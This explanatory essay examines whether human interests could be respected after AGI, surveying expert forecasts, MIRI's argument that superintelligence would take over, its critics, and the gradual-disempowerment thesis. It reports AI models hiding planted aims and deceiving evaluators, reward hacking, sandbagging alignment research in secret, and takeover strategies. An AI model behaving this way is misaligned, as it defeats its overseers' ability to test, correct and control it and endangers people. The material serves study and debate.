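# Is there a plausible future after AGI in which human interests are respected?

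## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or outperforms people at nearly all economically useful work. Nobody has built it yet, but some researchers have begun to study whether people would survive, live well and keep control of their own affairs in a world that no longer needs their labour. The question became a research topic of its own in 2025. On 14 July 2025, David Duvenaud, who holds a chair at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, convened a workshop on it with several colleagues. The following month, he wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that no one had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He added that it is "not obvious we're doomed", but that the best plan was still to "ask AI what to do and hope property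 rights hold".

This is one researcher's judgement after a day of mostly short talks. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* lists thirteen talks, eleven of them under fifteen minutes. Two of the talks contradicted each other on whether competition between states erodes their citizens' welfare. Duvenaud regretted that the organisers had not pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses about the future, so the gap he saw may partly reflect what the speakers set out to do. He considered brainstorming useful at this stage, even when a particular hypothesis sounds implausible, and thought it would also have shown more clearly how undeveloped the thinking is. He also worried that the event would make outsiders think experts had the problem under control.

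Two more workshops followed. The second, in San Diego on 3 December 2025, covered economics, culture and governance. The third was set for Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* asks which good stable states people might hope to reach, and whether any of them would "preserve non-competitive human values". The listed speakers included Paul Christiano, whose talk title, "A typical, reasonably-good future", sounds close to what Duvenaud had found missing.

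### Terms, and four interests that can come apart

Superintelligence is a stronger notion than AGI. It means AI that is far better than the best people in every important field. An arrangement that works with AGI may fail with superintelligence. People can plausibly check the work of a system that is about as good as they are, but it is much less clear that they could do so for one that is far better.

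Alignment is the degree to which an AI system or an institution does what the people it serves want. The definition includes institutions because a government can gradually stop doing what its citizens want, much as an AI system can gradually stop doing what its user wants. An AI system's principal is the person or group whose wishes it acts on. If the principal is, for example, a dictator or a company with no competitors, a perfectly aligned system may be bad for everyone else.

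An equilibrium is a situation that persists because nobody who could change it would gain by doing so. For example, a tax on AI companies that funds an income for everyone is an equilibrium only if nobody with the power to abolish the tax would be better off without it.

"Human interests" covers at least four things: survival, material welfare, freedom and a say in decisions, and a share of the long-run future, meaning some part in what happens to the resources and institutions that outlast us. A future can respect some of these and not others. For example, AI systems might do all the work in a country and give every citizen an income that would make them rich today. The country might still hold elections, but the winners sign whatever the AI systems of a few large owners draft, so no vote changes anything that matters. These citizens would be alive and rich but have no say in decisions,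 and the owners would decide whether they get a share of the long-run future.

If people had a comfortable income but no political say, some would call that a good outcome and others a defeat. Part of the disagreement about AGI is over values, as it is here, and the rest is over facts, such as whether the income would last. If people can keep it only as long as they can defend it politically, then losing their say will eventually leave them worse off.

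### What makes a trajectory plausible

An answer to Duvenaud's challenge must meet three requirements. First, it must describe a path from the present, with its existing companies, governments and rivalries, and not just a pleasant society in 2100. Second, it must explain why the end state would persist, since a settlement won't last if the strongest party would gain by breaking it. Third, it must not rely on a step that nobody knows how to take. A plan that starts with all governments agreeing to a treaty, or with engineers giving an AI system good values, leaves the whole problem unsolved.

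How strictly to apply that last requirement is a matter of judgement. People often start projects with a step unsolved, and sometimes solve it along the way. But a trajectory is no more plausible than its least plausible step, and anyone who proposes one should say which step that is.

The plan that Duvenaud called the best available starts from the present, since people already ask AI systems for advice and own property. But it offers only a hope that this arrangement would last. Whether owners who neither work nor fight could keep their property among far more capable parties is a separate dispute. The plan also assumes alignment, because it depends on AI systems whose advice deserves trust.

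The subject divides into two cases, depending on whether that assumption holds. If alignment fails, AI systems pursue aims that no one meant to give them, and human survival is in doubt. If alignment succeeds, the systems do what their principals want, and the open questions are who the principals are, what they want, and whether competition leaves them free to act on it. Even then, people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system disobeying anyone. Theorists of this outcome call it gradual disempowerment. The San Diego meeting was planned around the second case. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* assumes that AI will be transformative and that advanced AI "will be controllable or alignable", and then asks what comes next.

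It is reasonable to assume alignment in order to isolate another problem, but alignment is itself unsolved. A route to a good future that depends on this assumption is no more plausible than the assumption. The aligned and unaligned cases are also hard to separate cleanly because alignment comes in degrees. A system may serve its principal well in most matters and badly in a few important ones.

Any path to such a future starts from AI as it stands in late 2026, when no system does nearly all economically useful work but the best ones carry out hours of skilled work unaided. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, expresses this as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes at a given success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*,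 METR in May 2026 put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours on software tasks, at 80 percent success. The median expert on the institute's panel, answering that spring, expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October. It also discusses programs that propose and test improvements to themselves, but does not take them as proof that AI progress has begun to speed itself up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an intelligence explosion soon, meaning a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing pace. The group's November 2026 update is listed in the bibliography of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) as "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

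The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI much later. Its median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a median date of 2050. The institute's definition requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This demanding definition explains part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, since an intelligence explosion could begin well before any system met it.

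### What researchers and forecasters expect

Expectations about outcomes differ at least as much as expectations about dates. The broadest recent evidence comes from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth round of a survey that AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has run since 2016. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes the sample. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues for AI research. About 10 percent replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

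The figure that newspapers quote most is the probability respondents gave that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the same question in the 2023 round. The change in the mean is probably the better guide to how much opinion moved, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. When many of them say either 5 or 10 percent, a modest shift from one to the other is enough to double the median.

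AI Impacts has also asked respondents about the long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided their probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the medians for 2016, and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports the figures for 2023, from 2,704 responses.

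| Long-run impact on humanity | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 9% |

Researchers leaned towards good outcomes in both years, but less strongly in the later one. Some of the change may have come from AI Impacts widening its invitations from two venues to six. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 68 percent of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 48 percent of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

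Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the suspicion that the 2023 survey was skewed towards alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace responds to such worries by noting that the invitations obscured the topic, the project paid respondents, and 95 percent of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. The high completion rate makes it unlikely that less worried people quit in annoyance and skewed the results. But it doesn't show what the nine in ten people who never replied to the 2024 invitation think. According to Portfolio, the sample probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names.

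Self-selection can change the answers a great deal. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the extinction question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5 percent. Wording also matters. The 2024 respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but when they were asked when every occupation could be automated, which is nearly the same event, the date was 2098.

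Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the quartiles of the 2024 answers lie at 1, 10 and 25 percent, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. This goes a little too far, since about three quarters of the respondents put the probability of the worst outcomes at 25 percent or less. But the upper quartile is 25 times the lower, a wider gap than one would expect if people were reading the same evidence by a shared method.

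The Forecasting Research Institute asks both AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) narrower questions. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports answers from May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of all people within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10 percent if it is rapid, with systems that match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. In the rapid case, the median expert also gave about a 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040. That spring, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over twenty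 years to be positive, compared with 42 percent of the public.

Individual estimates run much higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* collects several from autumn 2026. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. The three men were answering different questions, and all three chose to speak out.

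None of these figures fully covers the four interests. The catastrophe question concerns survival, and the question about democracies concerns people's say. AI Impacts' headline question combines extinction with disempowerment, so a respondent who answers 10 percent may be thinking entirely of machines that kill everyone, or entirely of obedient machines controlled by very few people. One respondent could count the rich citizens without a vote as "on balance good" and another could count them as severe disempowerment. No question separately measures a share in the long-run future. The answers show how worried researchers are and, because AI Impacts keeps its wording nearly constant, how that worry changes, but they do not measure the risk. There is no record of earlier AGIs to check forecasts against, and publishing in machine learning does not particularly qualify someone to judge what owners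 and governments will do with obedient machines.

Still, more of the 2024 respondents worried about people using AI than about AI with aims of its own. Looking thirty years ahead, around 70 percent were substantially or extremely concerned about authoritarian control of populations, and about as many were this concerned about growing inequality. 46 percent were this concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. These figures show how many respondents were concerned, not how bad they thought each outcome would be. A respondent could well think misaligned AI is the less likely danger but by far the worse one.

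## The case that AI would pursue its own aims at human expense

The best-known argument that superintelligence would kill everyone comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They present it to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Hiscott's *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives their central claim as a prediction that, by default, whoever builds superhuman AI will lose control of it. MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025) covers much of the same ground, and in it the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

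The argument makes four claims:

1. Training selects for behaviour and does not fix what a system aims at.
2. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and more control.
3. A system far more capable than people could take both from them.
4. People would then die, because they are in the way or because the system has another use for the matter and energy they live on.

An AI system has an aim, in this sense, if it keeps steering towards some outcome and changes its approach when something gets in the way. It doesn't need to feel anything. The chess program Stockfish aims to win, switching plans as the position changes and never letting an opponent off out of mercy. The argument doesn't require AI systems to hate people either. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as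 a side effect".

The conclusion needs all four claims, and critics disagree about which one to reject. A reviewer in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a takeover would succeed, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. The reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled any of these questions and perhaps cannot.

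### Whether training can produce the right aims

Engineers build a modern AI system by training a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, rather than by writing out how it should act in each situation. The training procedure changes those values until the network's outputs score well. Suppose that one network has come to aim at helping users and another at getting high ratings from them. As long as helpful answers get the best ratings, both networks give the same answers, and because the score depends only on the outputs, training does not favor either network. Their answers will differ only when the second network finds a way to get high ratings without helping.

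Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people pass on their genes, but people ended up wanting many other things, such as sweet and fatty food, rather than wanting to pass on their genes as such. That taste once led to good nutrition and now leads to junk food. MIRI similarly expects an AI system to acquire aims that match the training target under training conditions but diverge from it once the system is capable enough to change its surroundings. The institute grants that machine learning is much less random than natural selection, but thinks the comparison holds because both build on whichever simple solution works first.

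Unlike natural selection, developers can examine what they have made and correct it. MIRI replies that testing stops being informative when it matters most. A system that knows it is being tested, and would lose its chance to act on its aims if it failed, has a reason to pass, whatever those aims are. The decisive test would be to give a superintelligence a real chance to seize power, and if it took that chance, nobody could run the test again. This argument is stronger than the analogy with evolution because it does not depend on how closely training resembles natural selection.

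In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the first AI systems that people could not stop from eliminating humanity will probably not want to do so. He puts the chance that they will at 20 percent, but would raise it to 50 percent if companies took only the precautions that ordinary commercial incentives encourage. Even if those systems leave humanity alive, he sees a 30 percent chance that human potential suffers some other permanent loss, for example because the AI serves a regime with abhorrent values.

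One of his reasons is that language models already represent what people value, which developers can use by having a model grade answers during training. He also cites work on "emergent misalignment", in which researchers found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow respect made it behave badly in many others. He infers that models represent something like "good by human standards" as a single direction, so that training which shifts one behavior along it also shifts others. Natural selection had no such concept to use, because early human brains contained no idea of genetic fitness that it could turn into a goal. A language model, by contrast, has a concept of decency before developers train it to be decent. But the link between behaviors helps only if developers reward the right ones, since training that accidentally rewards cheating could also make a model's other values worse.

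His other reason is that AI might solve the problem in time. A million copies of a system no smarter than the best human researchers, each running for what amounts to centuries, could probably work out how to align a superintelligence. The outcome then depends on whether such a system arrives before one that could take over. A misaligned AI researcher might do poor work on purpose, but Alexander points out that it would have its own reason to solve the problem, because it would want its successors to share its aims rather than have random ones. It would therefore have to do the real research in secret while handing in a convincing fake. He thinks people could plausibly catch this by using lie detectors, examining the system's internal workings, or offering one AI a reward for exposing another.

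MIRI calls plans of this kind unsound because they entrust the most delicate work to systems that nobody has yet made trustworthy. The disagreement is about whether people can check research they could not have done themselves. They probably can check some of it. For instance, they can test a method for detecting lies by planting lies and seeing whether it catches them. But they have no such test for a theory of how a superintelligence would behave once it had real power.

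### Whether most aims would lead to conflict

Money, energy and computing power are usually useful to a system, whatever its aim. The system is also more likely to achieve that aim if nobody switches it off or gives it a different one. Theorists call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final aims produce the same intermediate ones. MIRI therefore predicts conflict with humans without predicting what a superintelligence would ultimately want.

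The step is weaker for aims that have a natural end. A system whose goal is to prove one theorem may stop when it has the proof, while one whose goal is to prove as many as possible can always use more computers. MIRI argues that skill at long tasks is nearly the same as relentless pursuit of a goal, because obstacles keep arising in any long plan. That seems right about persistence within a task, but it doesn't follow that the system keeps going after the task is done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the related point that whether a system seeks power depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must do so.

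In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky's simplest argument against hoping for an easygoing superintelligence is that AI companies would not settle for one. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. One modest system would not stop anyone from building an ambitious one, just as people who retire after earning a million dollars don't stop others from becoming billionaires. He adds that a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it because that would take the least effort.

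His technical answer is that an aim ranging over the whole world is simpler to represent than one with an extra component that limits it in space, time and effort. If training leaves a system with a hundred assorted aims, at least one will probably be unlimited, and that one is enough to give the system a use for more energy, however much it has. This is a conjecture about what is simple for neural networks to represent. The commercial answer is stronger because it relies only on companies continuing to compete over capability. It would fail if governments enforced limits on what companies may build.

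### Whether people would lose

MIRI imagines that a superintelligence would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than people do. They would do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI expects them to beat humanity with better technology, as a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

MIRI concedes that experiments and construction would slow such a civilisation down, since thinking faster does not speed up physical processes such as melting metal. It expects a superintelligence to reduce the delay by planning more carefully, running simulations, and working with very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which can reproduce and be tested quickly. It is unclear how much delay would remain. One sceptic, commenting on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, listed what an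 AI would still have to obtain, including capital, energy, raw materials, robots and legal permission, and thought it nearly impossible to obtain all of this within days. He also thought that if progress were slow enough for an AI to do so, there would be several rival AI systems, with none in sole charge.

Several rivals would not necessarily be safer for people. Another participant in that discussion, who expected superintelligence within six months of AGI, compared them to the colonial powers, which fought one another constantly and still took other people's land. Slower progress would still give people time to notice a failed attempt. Alexander gives a 50 percent chance of a "warning shot" before the point of no return, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens the public as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon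 might make an attempt even with a poor chance of success, because it would have no chance if it waited.

Humanity's defeat also would not necessarily lead to its extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many places and circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. They could fail everywhere if a superintelligence needed the whole planet. If it needed only to hold power, it might leave most people alive but permanently disempowered.

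Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it confers, including easier access to dangerous inventions, whether or not any system escapes control. Superintelligence could therefore be dangerous even if a rogue AI is implausible. He thinks people who dismiss the rogue scenario have often mistakenly dismissed this larger risk too.

### What it would cost to leave people alone

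Soares argues that an AI that had taken over and was wholly indifferent to people would use Earth's living matter as well as the Sun and the asteroids, as long as that matter contained more energy than it took to collect. Earth is a small part of the solar system, but the AI would not have to choose between Earth and the rest. If it surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that captures a star's whole energy output, Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it. Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build a second, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

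An AI that spared people by leaving Earth its sunlight would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. At Earth's distance *d*, that light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc of area π*r*², so it catches a fraction *r*²/(4*d*²) of the total. With *r* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, this fraction is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

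Keeping people alive would take far less than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 billion watts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food wastes most of the sunlight it uses, so farms would need at least a hundred times as much. Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of the Sun's output to the same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. The table extends his comparison to smaller amounts of sunlight, assuming that the Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and that the world now uses about 20 trillion watts.

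| Allowance for people | Power in watts | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| The world's present energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 1 cent |
| Energy to run eight billion bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |

Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he would never miss it; he would have to want to. Someone who wants a $77 toy can buy it without being a billionaire, and a billionaire's wealth gives him no reason to buy a toy he doesn't want. Similarly, an AI that wanted people alive could keep them alive even in a much smaller solar system, but an AI that did not want this would gain slightly by using their sunlight for something else.

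People might hope to trade for their sunlight instead. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* disputes the assumption that the strong will generally rob the weak when they could trade with them. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the book's website, replies that for almost any problem a superintelligence might have, there is a more efficient solution than people. If that rules out trade, human survival depends on whether the AI cares about people.

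### Whether an AI would care a little

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts that an AI takeover would be terrible but does not think it would almost certainly kill everyone. Replying to Soares, he put the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at about 50 percent. He estimated that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Most of that gain comes from speed, since keeping Earth habitable would force the AI to build more slowly, which he guessed would delay it by about a month. That delay matters little to an AI planning for an extremely long future, because a month is less than one part in ten billion of even a billion years.

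Christiano argued that if sparing humanity took only about a trillionth of an AI's resources, almost any preference about whether people live or die would outweigh the gain from taking those resources. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. Societies spend far more than that on protecting wild places, and even on respecting gods they doubt exist. An AI that had learned from human culture and dealt with people throughout its development might easily end up with some slight concern for them. It might also expect a reward for restraint, perhaps from another civilisation that values human life, or because it can't rule out that the takeover is a simulation run to test its behaviour.

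Yudkowsky and Christiano both think that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare humans just because doing so would take few resources, and that the outcome depends on what the AI wants. Yudkowsky concludes that people will die unless someone solves alignment. Christiano thinks alignment could fail badly enough to allow a takeover and still leave the AI with the small amount of concern for humans needed to keep them alive.

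Soares replied that he thought it moderately likely an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans". He does not count this as survival, because a powerful system with that preference might satisfy it best by replacing people with something it liked better. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and then redesign it so that animals no longer suffer. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the book's website, argues against treating alignment as a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time could do so for many reasons, and most of them would not lead it to give people 5 percent, or any other share, of a good future.

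The objection works well against a preference for having human-like things around, but less well against a norm of leaving existing beings alone. Another participant in the same discussion thought AI systems might pick up such a norm from human culture. The norm would give an AI no reason to create people if none existed, but killing existing people and making better copies would violate it. Nobody knows which kind of concern training is more likely to produce, or whether either would survive as the system became more capable.

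Soares also said he was not highly confident that people would be denied some small future, such as a place in an alien zoo. He had given the question little thought because he cares mainly about who gets the rest of the universe. A participant objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families live, so anyone who tells the public that everyone will die should have good grounds for that specific claim. The objection is fair, and it shows how much two of these interests can differ. Keeping people alive would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources, while giving them a real share in the long-run future could take a great deal.

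Even if AI systems cared slightly about people, that might not be enough to keep people alive. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human death after a takeover is war between AI systems. A system at war might strip Earth of resources it would otherwise have left alone, because a lead of a few days could decide which system wins, even though it matters little to AI systems as a group. Weaker systems might have to kill many people to take over. Others might want something incompatible with human life, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. He thinks each of these is more likely than an AI killing everyone for resources out of pure indifference.

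### Estimates of the death toll

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI took over, though he describes the piece as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He expects about half of all living people to die in a takeover, and he gives a 25 percent chance that everyone does. He counts it as death if an AI alters people against their will until they are effectively someone else.

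He thinks the largest part of the danger is industrial growth that makes Earth uninhabitable. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the AI might be impatient, might be racing against others, or might never act on such a minor priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then raises the odds of survival somewhat, because the AI might care a good deal about people or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 15 percent chance that industrial growth kills everyone, and a 25 percent chance that it kills either everyone or a large fraction of people.

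If industrial growth does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about 25 percent of people, with a 5 percent chance that it kills everyone. A few AI systems might also want to kill people as an end in itself, which he thinks adds a 4 percent chance of extinction. His total combines the 25 percent chance of extinction with the deaths of about 35 percent of people in the remaining cases.

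The figure of 85 percent matters most and is the hardest to defend. A reader who replied to Greenblatt's notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Using 15 percent in the same calculation lowers the chance that a small motive exists and suffices from 68 percent to 12 percent. The reader reasoned that if an AI had genuine concern for actual people, alignment would have largely worked and there would have been no takeover. This argument is good if concern for people is hard to instil, but poor if such concern is common and the AI took over because it cared more about something else.

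Greenblatt thinks such disagreements should make little difference to what people do now. If half of humanity survives, the survivors still have no power over what happens next, and an AI decides how well they live.

### What the behaviour of present systems can show

The dispute over aims is partly empirical, since researchers can study whether present systems keep the aims their developers intended. The evidence each side cites usually bears on a single step of the argument. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported giving a model secret instructions during training. According to MIRI, the model hid these instructions during evaluations and reasoned, rather incompetently, about when to lie so that its evaluators would release it. Later that year, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1-preview.

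These results support the claim that behavioural tests can miss a hidden aim. Because the Anthropic researchers had planted the aim, their experiment is little evidence that ordinary training creates one. The models were also far weaker than those of 2026. MIRI expects models to get better at deception as their general ability grows, and warns against dismissing it just because the first attempts were clumsy.

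Cheating is closer to what the argument predicts. Alexander notes that many current systems "reward-hack", meaning they find ways to score well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. This happens without anyone deliberately causing it. But cheating on a programming exercise shows only that a system pursues the score during that exercise, not that it has any aim that lasts from one task to the next, let alone one that would give it a reason to seize power.

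On the other side, Alexander finds language models "surprisingly friendly and non-plotting". Their failures, such as talking about goblins far too often, are bizarre and uncoordinated and do not look like patient plotting. Earlier theorists' worry that nobody could teach a machine the full complexity of human values now looks overstated. However, a system could describe those values perfectly without acting on them, using the knowledge only to get good ratings.

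Good behaviour also becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable. Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned one passes a safety test 99 percent of the time. If a misaligned system is clumsy and passes only half the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 50 percent to about 34 percent. If a misaligned system is skilled enough to recognise the test and also passes 99 percent of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 50 percent. Developers could therefore learn almost nothing about the aims of a far more capable system from a perfect test record.

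Bad behaviour remains informative for longer than good behaviour, because a capable system with hidden aims has no reason to reveal them. But a weak system may misbehave because it is confused, and a stronger successor may not share the fault. Sienicki and Sienicki separate evidence about existing systems from extrapolation to future ones, and note that support for one step of a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the rest. A model that deceives its testers shows that deception is possible, but not that its successors would want the Sun, could take it, or would let people freeze.

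Interpretability researchers try to get stronger evidence, the kind a system cannot fake by behaving well, by reading a network's internal workings directly. Alexander expects them to develop very good probes for deception without ever fully understanding the networks. He also expects some developers to use the probes in training, penalizing a system whenever a probe detects deceit. That could make the system honest, or it could teach the system to deceive in ways the probe does not detect.

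## The case that humans lose influence even when AI obeys

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if every AI system reliably did what its principal wanted.

The argument rests on six claims. The economy, the state and culture now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will. People keep them that way partly on purpose, such as by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly by doing the work and thinking that all three depend on. If AI does that work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a market or government already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people do. Problems in one system spread to the others. If all three drift far enough from what people want, people will be unable to command resources or affect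 what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends most on the part about work. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer has money because other people pay for the customer's own work. None of them has to care about the others. As Duvenaud said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this protection because nobody has ever lived without it. Even the cruellest governments needed people to grow food and staff the police, and those that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

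Alignment doesn't restore this protection and may remove it sooner, because a company will hand more work to an AI system it trusts than to one that might sabotage the job.

### Work and spending

In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60 percent of GDP (the value of everything a country produces in a year) for over a century. People spend much of what they earn, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. In this economy, people mostly make things for other people. If AI does the work, the money that used to go to workers goes to whoever owns the AI. Unless somebody redistributes it, most people can then buy less and have less influence over what companies make.

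Even if workers today spent all their pay, about a seventh of consumer spending would have to come from other sources, such as dividends, benefits or borrowing. So people can be customers without working, but they must own something valuable or have someone who will give them money.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sums to do and what the answers mean. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to learn the more complex work too, which would leave displaced workers with no better job to move into. In a simplified model they plot, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising pay in the early years would therefore not refute the argument.

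Economists usually reply that comparative advantage will keep people employed. Even if machines are better at everything, their time is limited, and both sides gain if people take the tasks at which they are least inferior, so there should always be some wage at which a person is worth hiring. Duvenaud accepts the theory but thinks it leaves out the trouble of employing people. For example, companies would not want to hire 12-year-olds for a dollar an hour even if the law allowed it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that machines may eventually do everything a person can do for less than the cost of feeding that person. By then factories and offices will run at machine speed, and a human worker would slow them down and make errors that need correcting.

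Competition could lead companies to replace people even if they have nothing against them. A company that keeps people checking every decision would lose business to one that doesn't, and a hospital that gave an operation to a human surgeon would look reckless if a machine were safer. Regulation could encourage this too, because minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes apply to human workers and have few equivalents for AI. People would also have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, so employers might run short of skilled workers even before machines could do the work.

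### Taxes, soldiers and law

A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and let them run businesses. If most of its revenue comes from the profits of AI companies, that reason weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which depend on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. How well the historical record supports the comparison is a separate question.

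Governments also need people to carry out their orders. Soldiers, police officers and officials can refuse, and a ruler who mistreats the population they come from risks a coup or revolt. Duvenaud points out that a man who announces on the radio that he is the new president still has to convince the army, and anyone who knows a soldier can call and ask who is in charge. If robots do the fighting, whoever has administrator access to them doesn't need to convince anyone.

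Elections could continue, and politicians would still make the decisions, but they would rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them, and what the current law is. The law might become so complex that citizens could not deal with it without help.

Duvenaud also expects people without jobs to become something like full-time activists, because they could get richer only by persuading the government to pay their group more. That would give governments a reason to see political participation as destabilizing and to reduce it. This part of the argument seems weaker, because many pensioners live largely on state payments and vote in large numbers, and democracies have not taken away their vote. But pensioners live alongside workers whose taxes the government needs, and if nobody had a job there would be no such workers.

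### AI as author and companion

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture, which includes beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media, as something that evolves as ideas compete for followers. In the past every idea needed people to pass it on, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that by his account rejected both violence and sex. This dependence on people was always a weak protection, since many harmful ideas have lasted for centuries, but it limited how much harm an idea could do and still survive.

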